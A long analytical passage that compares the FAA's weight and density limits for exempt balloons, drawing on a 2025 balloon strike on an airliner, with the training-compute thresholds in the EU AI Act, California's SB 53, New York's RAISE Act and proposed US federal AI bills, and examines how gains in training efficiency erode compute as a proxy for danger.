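|---|---|---|
| Cube, 3.4 inches each way | 3.3 oz per sq in | 3.3 oz per sq in |
| Column, 2 × 2 × 10 inches | 9.6 oz per sq in | 1.9 oz per sq in |

The regulation's method gives the column a density figure almost three times the cube's, even though the column should do less damage in a side-on collision. The figure doesn't affect WindBorne, because its payload weighs less than four pounds. But an operator who copied the design with a five-pound payload could turn an exempt balloon into a regulated one.

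All of this concerns how bad a collision would be. A hazard also includes how likely it is, and none of the four triggers measures that. A simple way to put the parts together is

expected harm per year = flights × hours per flight at airliner heights × chance of a collision per hour × harm per collision.

Weight, density and line strength all belong to the last term.

Exempt balloons vary widely in how long they spend at the heights where airliners fly. A weather balloon with a radiosonde typically rises at 800 to 1,200 feet per minute, bursts at around 100,000 feet, and comes down under a parachute at 1,200 feet per minute or more. It therefore spends about 20 minutes in total between 30,000 and 40,000 feet, where most airliners cruise. The balloon over Utah stayed within 200 feet of 36,000 feet throughout its last hour.

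WindBorne's balloons can stay up for weeks, climbing and descending many times to sample the air. Hutchinson (2026), in *WindBorne Atlas*, traced one from takeoff on 17 January 2025 to landing on 31 January. A balloon that spent a tenth of such a flight between 30,000 and 40,000 feet would be there for about 34 hours, a hundred times as long as a radiosonde. The rule exempts both kinds of balloon and does not distinguish between them.

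The number of flights is also growing. In mid-2026 WindBorne was launching every day from 21 sites around the world, and Hutchinson put its fleet at a quarter the size of the global radiosonde network. A limit on each balloon's payload doesn't limit the number of flights. If ten times as many balloons fly, all within the limits, the expected number of collisions rises about tenfold, but nobody's duties change.

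A proxy *drifts* when changes in technology weaken it over time, without anyone trying to avoid the rule. The balloon limits appear to have drifted. When the rule took effect in 1964, the weather balloons of the day rose, burst and fell within hours, so a light payload usually meant less time among aircraft as well as a weaker impact in a collision. Small electronics have since made it possible to steer a 2.4-pound balloon across continents for weeks, so payload weight is now a poor guide to how long a balloon will stay among aircraft.

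### What WindBorne changed

WindBorne at first defended the balloon by citing the rules. Its statement of 20 October said that the system was designed to be safe in a mid-air collision, and that this was the purpose of the FAA and international weight limits. The company followed the FAA's rules on size and design, and it filed an alert to pilots for every launch, which the rules for exempt balloons don't require. But Dean wrote the same week that the injury was unacceptable "regardless of what the official regulations are".

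WindBorne's remedies mostly concern things the rule leaves out. Within days the company had changed its flight software to keep balloons away from the band from 30,000 to 40,000 feet. By 20 November, this had cut the fleet's time there by about 50%, according to its *UA1093 Update* (2025). If air traffic is spread evenly through the band, halving the time there halves the chance of a collision but doesn't change the energy of any collision that does occur.

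The company also began automatically emailing air traffic controllers every two hours about the balloons in their airspace, and alerting them when each balloon enters or leaves. Controllers could previously consult a live dashboard. Another system compares the balloons' paths with live aircraft positions, but in November the company was still testing the software to steer balloons out of the way.

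WindBorne also set out to reduce the harm from collisions that these measures fail to prevent. Besides reshaping the ballast, it was testing less dense ballast materials and trying to make the whole payload lighter. It announced an aviation safety advisory board to calculate impact forces and study aircraft structures, aiming to make the worst possible damage "merely cosmetic". Such calculations go beyond checking a payload against the four-pound limit. WindBorne has not published results showing how much the new ballast reduces harm, so the reduction remains a design goal.

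The alert that WindBorne filed for the Utah balloon shows the limits of notice at launch. The balloon left Spokane, Washington, at 11:29 a.m. mountain time on 15 October. The alert covered launch operations there and expired at 5 p.m. that day, nearly 14 hours before the collision, which happened several hundred miles away. The launch notice that the 2025 committee proposed for exempt balloons would help controllers most during the climb, and would do much less for a crew that met the balloon the next day.

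The committee's second proposal fits such flights better. The FAA would gather tracking data from public websites and from commercial operators willing to share it, and show the data to controllers. The committee estimated that public sites can already locate 97% of exempt balloons. However, most of those are radiosondes, and commercial operators like WindBorne use private systems, so the FAA would most need operators' cooperation to track the balloons that spend longest at airliner heights.

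### What the accident record can show

The FAA's 2025 committee also searched three databases of incident reports from 2012 to 2024: mandatory reports from air traffic controllers, voluntary reports from controllers, and confidential reports that anyone in aviation can send to NASA. It reviewed 532 reports and judged 368 relevant, including 19 strikes and another 160 cases in which a balloon disrupted traffic or made a pilot take evasive action.

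The body of the committee's report describes two balloon strikes after which pilots reported damage or trouble. In one, a pressurised aircraft flying at more than 300 knots above 15,000 feet had possible damage to a windshield seal. In the other, the pilot had to restart an engine. Both aircraft landed without declaring an emergency or diverting. The committee nevertheless wrote in its summary that it had not found "a single report of aircraft damage that could be attributed to" an unmanned free balloon.

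The two statements are compatible if "attributed" means "established". Pilots often couldn't tell whether they had hit a balloon or a drone, and the committee deliberately included doubtful cases. But someone who read only the summary would think nobody had ever reported damage. The first case resembles a milder version of flight 1093.

An earlier committee's numbers are hard to reconcile with these. The FAA's *ARC Recommendations Report* (2017) counted 17 collisions in the controllers' mandatory reports for 2012 to 2016. Four or five involved "large" balloons, and none caused damage. The 2025 committee also found 17 collisions in that database, but over 13 years, and two had reported damage. Either the collisions stopped after 2016, which seems unlikely, or the two committees sorted the reports differently. Neither explains how it decided what counted as a collision.

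At 78,000 flights a year, 19 strikes in 13 years comes to about one reported strike for every 53,000 flights. The 2017 committee's figures, 17 collisions in an estimated 376,500 flights, give one in 22,000. These are rough estimates, because some of the strikes may have been drones or party balloons, and some real ones may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

WindBorne had made a little over 4,000 launches when its balloon apparently hit flight 1093. A single collision is weak evidence about a rate. By the usual statistical standard, it is consistent with anything from about one collision in 700 launches to one in 160,000, a range that includes the one in 53,000 figure. The main reason to think WindBorne's balloons are more likely to hit an aircraft is the time they spend at airliner heights.

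The record is even less informative about the four-pound limit. The 2025 committee's data didn't include balloon size, so they can't be used to compare strikes by exempt and regulated balloons, let alone strikes by one-pound and four-pound payloads. Most exempt flights also carry light radiosondes, about 73,000 of the 77,200 a year, and these would hit a cruising airliner with only about 3 kJ. At most 4,200 exempt flights a year carry anything else, and many of those payloads are light too.

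Thirteen years with few reports of damage are good evidence that radiosondes are safe, but poor evidence about three-pound payloads, which would carry about 13 times as much energy as a radiosonde and have flown far less often. The record would probably look much the same if the limit had been one pound or ten.

### Whether to study the limits again

The 2017 committee asked for a new study of the limits because it had found no research to support any particular numbers. It wanted the FAA to prioritize revising the limits and to do the analysis very soon.

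The committee knew of some possible sources of evidence. The research organisation MITRE had briefed it on models of how often balloons and aircraft meet. The FAA's commercial space office had presented findings on how well aircraft survive falling rocket debris, and FAA-sponsored researchers were studying collisions with drones. Together these cover both the chance of a collision and the harm it does.

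When the 2025 committee rejected the study for lack of evidence of a problem, it added that nothing in the voluntary reports suggested that changing the limits would affect operations. It also declined to endorse a separate safety assessment of current balloon flights, because it thought the FAA should save such assessments for rulemaking, where they test a proposed change. Its members thought the existing division reflected a real difference in danger.

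This position has some merit, because a study would cost money and stricter limits would burden schools and universities that fly cheap, light payloads. The committee also represented more than the balloon industry. Balloon companies, including WindBorne, had three of the 12 votes, and the airline pilots' union, the controllers' union and the main airline association voted too. All 12 concurred with the report.

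Still, the argument depends on the accident record, which can't show whether a limit is safe because few exempt balloons had carried three or four pounds at cruising heights. The committee itself wrote that it must be willing to look beyond safety assumptions from the 1960s, which is hard to do without the kind of study it turned down.

The Flight 1093 collision happened while committee members were approving the final text of their advice. They met again, decided it would be premature to change anything before the NTSB finished its analysis, and published on 7 November 2025, 13 days before the preliminary report came out. They added that the FAA should take the collision into account if investigators attributed it to a balloon, and they offered to reconvene.

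The weight limits are best understood as a ranking of payloads by danger. At a given speed, a heavier payload hits harder, and a denser one concentrates the force if it strikes end-on. Nothing in the physics or the record suggests that danger begins at four pounds, and one payload at about 60% of that weight has apparently broken an airliner's windshield. If the FAA lowered the limit to two pounds, or even one, the 73,000 radiosonde flights would stay exempt, and the change could affect at most the other 4,200. It might not prevent much harm, though, because a one-pound balloon that lingers at 36,000 feet may be a greater hazard than a five-pound one that passes through in ten minutes.

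## How AI laws use compute thresholds

A US balloon operator has one set of limits to check, but an AI developer may have several, because the European Union and three US states have passed frontier AI laws and members of Congress have proposed more. Most of these laws and proposals use a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They differ more in the other conditions they combine with the threshold and in what a developer must do after passing it.

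### The first compute threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained what *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the "first living example of a compute threshold". The order dealt with general-purpose models that could seriously endanger the public, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon. Companies developing one had to tell the federal government about their training runs, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the model's weights (the parameters it had learned) from theft. The order told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report. Until it did, three figures applied:

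- more than 10^26 operations, for any model
- more than 10^23 operations, for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA
- a top speed of 10^20 operations per second, for a cluster of connected chips in one data centre.

The last figure applies to hardware rather than models. A cluster of that speed, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The government could therefore learn which companies were able to train a very large model before they trained one.

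Like the density trigger in the balloon rule, the biological threshold set a stricter limit for things that seem more dangerous for their size. A model could normally be trained with up to 10^26 operations without a report, but the limit was 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological data. Neither California's SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, has a separate threshold for biological models.

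The order imposed only reporting duties. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, gives its compute threshold a weaker legal role than US laws do. A model belongs to the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but the provider can argue that it doesn't. US laws make compute part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer can dispute only the compute count.

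Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that a model will pass it. The provider can include arguments that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected few to succeed.

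That may change as AI advances, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, while the compute threshold stays the same. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2024. A provider that trained a model with the same amount of compute today could argue, often correctly, that it is far less capable than the most advanced models.

The Commission can also designate a model for the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, even if the model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market there.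 A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

The FAA has no similar designation power under the balloon regulation. If it did, it could apply subpart D to a 2.4-pound balloon because the balloon spends days at the altitudes where airliners fly.

The lower EU figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, not the Act itself. The Commission uses it together with the test of what a model can generate. Meeting both criteria indicates that a model is general-purpose, but other facts can override this. For example, the guidelines describe a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. It meets both criteria but is not general-purpose, because it does only one narrow job.

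The duties that begin at 10^23 FLOP are mostly paperwork. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. Heavier duties, including protecting the model against theft and tampering, apply only in that tier.

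These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus amendments of 2026 mainly concern other parts of the Act, such as the timetable for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's original proposal for them did not change the 10^25 presumption or the designation procedure.

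### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. The bill would have covered models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model, with its own duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

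SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies only to developers and divides them into two groups. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must:

- publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
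- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Its reports on new models must summarise its risk assessments, and it must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no such penalty.

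The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot escape it by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. Like the 12-pound limit on a balloon's whole payload, the test applies to a total.

According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the sponsors raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

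New York's RAISE Act now takes the same approach as California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 identified large developers by their spending on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, but CSIS lists it as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protection.

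The third state law is Illinois's Senate Bill 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the bill awaited the governor's signature, groups the bill's definitions with those of California and New York. All three laws apply their revenue test only to large frontier developers.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but several bills have used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and others. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June that would have exempted every developer with revenue below $50 million, however large its models. The July bill moved the revenue test to a higher tier, so 10^26 operations alone is enough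 to qualify for the lowest tier.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

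Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it. The two higher tiers apply only to developers that pass the compute threshold and both money tests.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with possible renewal, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day. This power depends on compute but not revenue, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. The Secretary could not use it to stop a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25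 operations, even with strong evidence that the model was about to cause a disaster.

The House referred the bill to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Trahan has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared it with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The July bill would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports, while the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place.

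The two newer proposals would impose heavier duties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.

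Hashim and colleagues describe the duties in all three bills but not the triggers. An announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier models" without giving a figure. Earlier bills used 10^26, but MONITOR and SAFE AI may not. The choice of trigger also matters more for these two bills, because they would require a licence to release a model, and Heim and Koessler argued that a measure as crude as compute should trigger only modest duties.

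SAFE AI would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of the main inputs, so the government could limit it directly as well as use it to decide which models to examine.

The U.S. Congress bill *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, was available to users in the United States, and was either general-purpose or designed for a sensitive field such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. A specialised biology model below 10^26 would have been exempt, though the executive order then in force had set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. The bill lapsed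 when that Congress ended.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to submit these models to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules with the US balloon regulation. It leaves out MONITOR and SAFE AI because their triggers are unclear, and the Illinois law because it follows the California pattern.

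| Rule and status | Proxy | Threshold | Structure | Main duties | Backstop duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US balloon rule, in force since 1964 | Payload weight, areal density, line strength | Four limits | Any-of | Notice, tracking, equipment | Yes, for every balloon |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | Training compute, cluster speed | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data; 10^20 per second for clusters | Any-of | Reports to the government | No |
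| EU general-purpose tier, in force | Training compute, type of output | 10^23 | All-of, as an indication | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Only bans on certain uses |
| EU systemic-risk tier, in force | Training compute, or Commission's assessment | 10^25 for the presumption | Any-of | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Only bans on certain uses |
| SB 53, all frontier developers, in force | Training compute | 10^26 | Single trigger | Reports on models and incidents | No |
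| SB 53, large developers, in force | Training compute, revenue | 10^26 and $500 million a year | All-of | Safety framework, risk summaries | No |
| RAISE Act, large developers, from January 2027 | Training compute, revenue | 10^26 and $500 million a year | All-of | Safety framework, incident reports in 72 hours | No |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier, July 2026 bill | Training compute | 10^26 | Single trigger | Reports on models and incidents | No |
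| FRONTIER Act, higher tiers, July 2026 bill | Training compute, revenue, AI spending | 10^26 and both money tests | All-of | Framework and audit, then outside verification | No |

None of the AI rules has a backstop duty like section 101.7 of the balloon regulation. The closest is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain practices whatever a model's size, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm. But a developer can create a serious hazard without engaging in any of the listed practices.

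In the United States, someone harmed by an AI model can sue its developer for negligence even if the model is below every compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could consider a model's training compute when deciding whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. Such lawsuits normally follow an injury, as enforcement of section 101.7 usually does.

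Some hypothetical developers illustrate how the structures work. Each has only one model and offers it in both California and the EU.

| Training compute and finances | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP; revenue $20 billion a year | General-purpose tier, unless the Commission designates it | Exempt | Exempt |
| 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP; revenue $20 billion a year | Presumed systemic risk | Exempt | Exempt |
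| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue $400 million a year; $1.5 billion spent on AI in three years | Presumed systemic risk | Lower tier | Large tier |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; no revenue; $8 billion spent on AI in three years | Presumed systemic risk | Lower tier | Lowest tier |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue $20 billion a year; $30 billion spent on AI in three years | Presumed systemic risk | Upper tier | Very large tier |

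The third developer is too small for California's heavier duties but would have to publish a safety framework under the federal bill, because $50 million over three years is a much lower threshold than $500 million in one. The fourth has raised a lot of money but sells nothing yet. It has spent eight times what the large tier requires but would still be in the lowest tier, because the bill requires developers to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds. If meeting either one were enough, this developer would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

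The EU column is the only one in which a company's revenue and spending don't matter. Those figures indicate whether a company can afford to comply, which a legislature can reasonably consider, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous its model is.

### Who can change the number

The balloon limits have stood since 1964, and changing them would take a new regulation. Lawmakers who set AI compute thresholds knew that their figures would become outdated sooner, and most included a way to revise or review them.

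The European Commission has the most freedom to change its threshold. It can raise or lower the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

California's legislature kept the power to change SB 53's definition of a developer. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists that power among the provisions removed. The Department of Technology will review the bill's definitions each year from 2027, but can only recommend changes. Similarly, under the US Senate's 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

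The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new official at the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and take account of advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware brings more developers over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if many of their models are harmless. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but the official would have to ask Congress to do that.

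### How many models the thresholds catch

The research group Epoch AI estimated that by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and only two had taken more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites these estimates and forecasts how the numbers will grow.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
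|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts from the total computing power available for AI. One estimate, based on past training runs, was that it would grow 6.3-fold a year. Another, based on the supply of chips and data centres, was 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the second estimate three times as much weight and got about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

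Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The split was fairly stable from 2017 to 2023, with most of the compute going to the largest models. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the biggest. They assumed that this split would continue and calculated how many models of each size the available compute could train.

The result depends heavily on the share of the year's training compute that goes into the largest training run. At most two developers can train a model of that size if the share is half, and at most twenty can if it is 5%. Past shares varied widely, and the forecast allows for anything from 5% to 50%, which helps explain its broad ranges.

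The number of models that any law covers could be higher or lower than the forecast. It could be lower because, for example, some models will be available only in China, and developers may avoid releasing a model where it would be regulated. It could be higher because companies that substantially modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the EU would treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, indicate that it generally will for those that generate from text. The data came from a list of notable models, which leaves out less prominent ones, so the median forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high.

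US laws mostly regulate developers, and one developer can have several models above the compute threshold. The number of companies with duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act should therefore be well below 81, and the revenue test will exempt some of these companies from the heavier duties.

The EU and California thresholds also increasingly cover the same models. In April 2025, one in 15 of the models above the EU's threshold was also above California's. Median forecasts put that share at about half by the end of 2028. California's threshold, which once covered only a couple of exceptional models, would then cover dozens without having been changed.

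Some critics already think the lower threshold covers too much. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked a draft bill that set its threshold at 10^25 and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In the forecast, the number of models above 10^25 does grow, but not to the scale Sacks describes, at least before 2029. Its upper figure is 306 models from developers all over the world.

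For comparison, the FAA's rules cover about 810 regulated balloon flights a year. A regulator could easily keep a register of 306 models, but checking safety tests and risk assessments for that many would take far more expert staff than reading balloon launch notices. Kumar and Manning warn that governments which underestimate the number of models may not build enough capacity.

They also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, so a regulator's workload would stay roughly level. But a developer could not be sure whether a planned model would be covered, since that would depend on what competitors trained in the meantime. And as the largest runs grew, new models as powerful as those regulated a few years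 earlier would be exempt, whether or not society had become better at coping with them.

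## How well training compute tracks the danger of a model

A pound of payload strikes with the same energy at a given speed in 2026 as it did in 1964. No law of physics fixes what a model can do after 10^26 operations of training, and developers now get far more from each operation than they did when governments first chose that number. Training compute is also further removed from harm than a payload's weight is. Four steps connect them:

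1. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, so it gets better at predicting text.
2. Lower prediction error makes the model more capable.
3. A more capable model makes more serious harm possible.
4. Access, safeguards and outside defences decide whether that harm happens.

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through three correlations: compute with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. None is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

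Errors add up along such a chain. To take invented figures, suppose each of the three correlations is 0.8, where 1 would be perfect, and the errors in one link are unrelated to those in the next. The correlation from end to end is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51 squared).

### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds partly because they are convenient. Developers know a model's training compute early, cloud companies can check it, and small developers fall below the threshold. They also rely on *scaling laws*, the regular curves along which prediction error falls as compute rises. For a given model design and training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer might lower it without making the model much less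 capable.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker disagreed that year, questioning compute as a proxy for risk and warning that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accepted that these were relevant challenges, but replied that a threshold can be crude because it only needs to pick out models for closer examination.

The remaining disagreement was about how quickly compute thresholds might become less effective at filtering out dangerous models. Regulators can adjust a filter that weakens slowly, but a sudden failure lets dangerous models through before anyone has revised it. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual.

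They also recommended counting only the compute used in *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later stages, known as post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of for a language model was about 14%. Yet they cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Pretraining compute was therefore already an imperfect measure of capability, and it became a worse one later in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

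### More capability from each operation

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, called *pretraining loss* or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be zero for a perfect predictor and ln 2, about 0.69, for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half.

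With a fixed training method, loss falls predictably as compute grows. Better methods reach the same loss with fewer operations. *Effective compute* combines the two:

effective compute = C × A

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and A is the efficiency of the method relative to a reference year, when A equals 1. Two models with the same effective compute should predict text about equally well.

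Suppose A triples each year, and a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP today. A second developer with a tenth of the compute needs methods ten times as efficient to match it, which takes

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

The true growth rate is hard to measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the second developer would wait 3.6 years.

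This rate is probably too low for the largest models. The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than California's threshold, and included only public methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and a lot for large ones, so A depends on C. In the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that pretraining methods new in 2026 made compute about three times as effective. That is an outsider's estimate, but it makes a yearly tripling look plausible.

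The 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The table shows how much compute a developer would need, after three years of progress, to match a 10^26 FLOP model from that time.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (from Patel and Han's results) | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years |
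| 3-fold (illustration) | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years |

In the first case the model is well below California's threshold. In the second it is below the EU's as well.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took much less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, the figures include post-training. Nesov points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

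SB 53 could therefore require Anthropic to report on its largest model but not on another that is almost as capable. McCandlish acknowledged that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

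Payload weight still measures the energy of a balloon collision as well as it ever did. What has changed is how long a light balloon can stay among aircraft, which the rule never measured. With AI, the change is in the first step from compute to danger, the relationship between compute and how well a model predicts.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5, information that AI companies rarely share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki proposed that developers compare losses and use them to set shared safety standards.

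overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Newer models have losses below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models over time. All the losses were measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would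 take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

How this affects a compute threshold depends on the cause. If OpenAI simply used more compute, its new models are further above the thresholds, and the rules are working as intended. If it found better methods, a fixed threshold is becoming a worse measure of danger several times faster than before. The loss record isn't enough to tell which happened, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

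Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. This fits the data Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast rate may not last.

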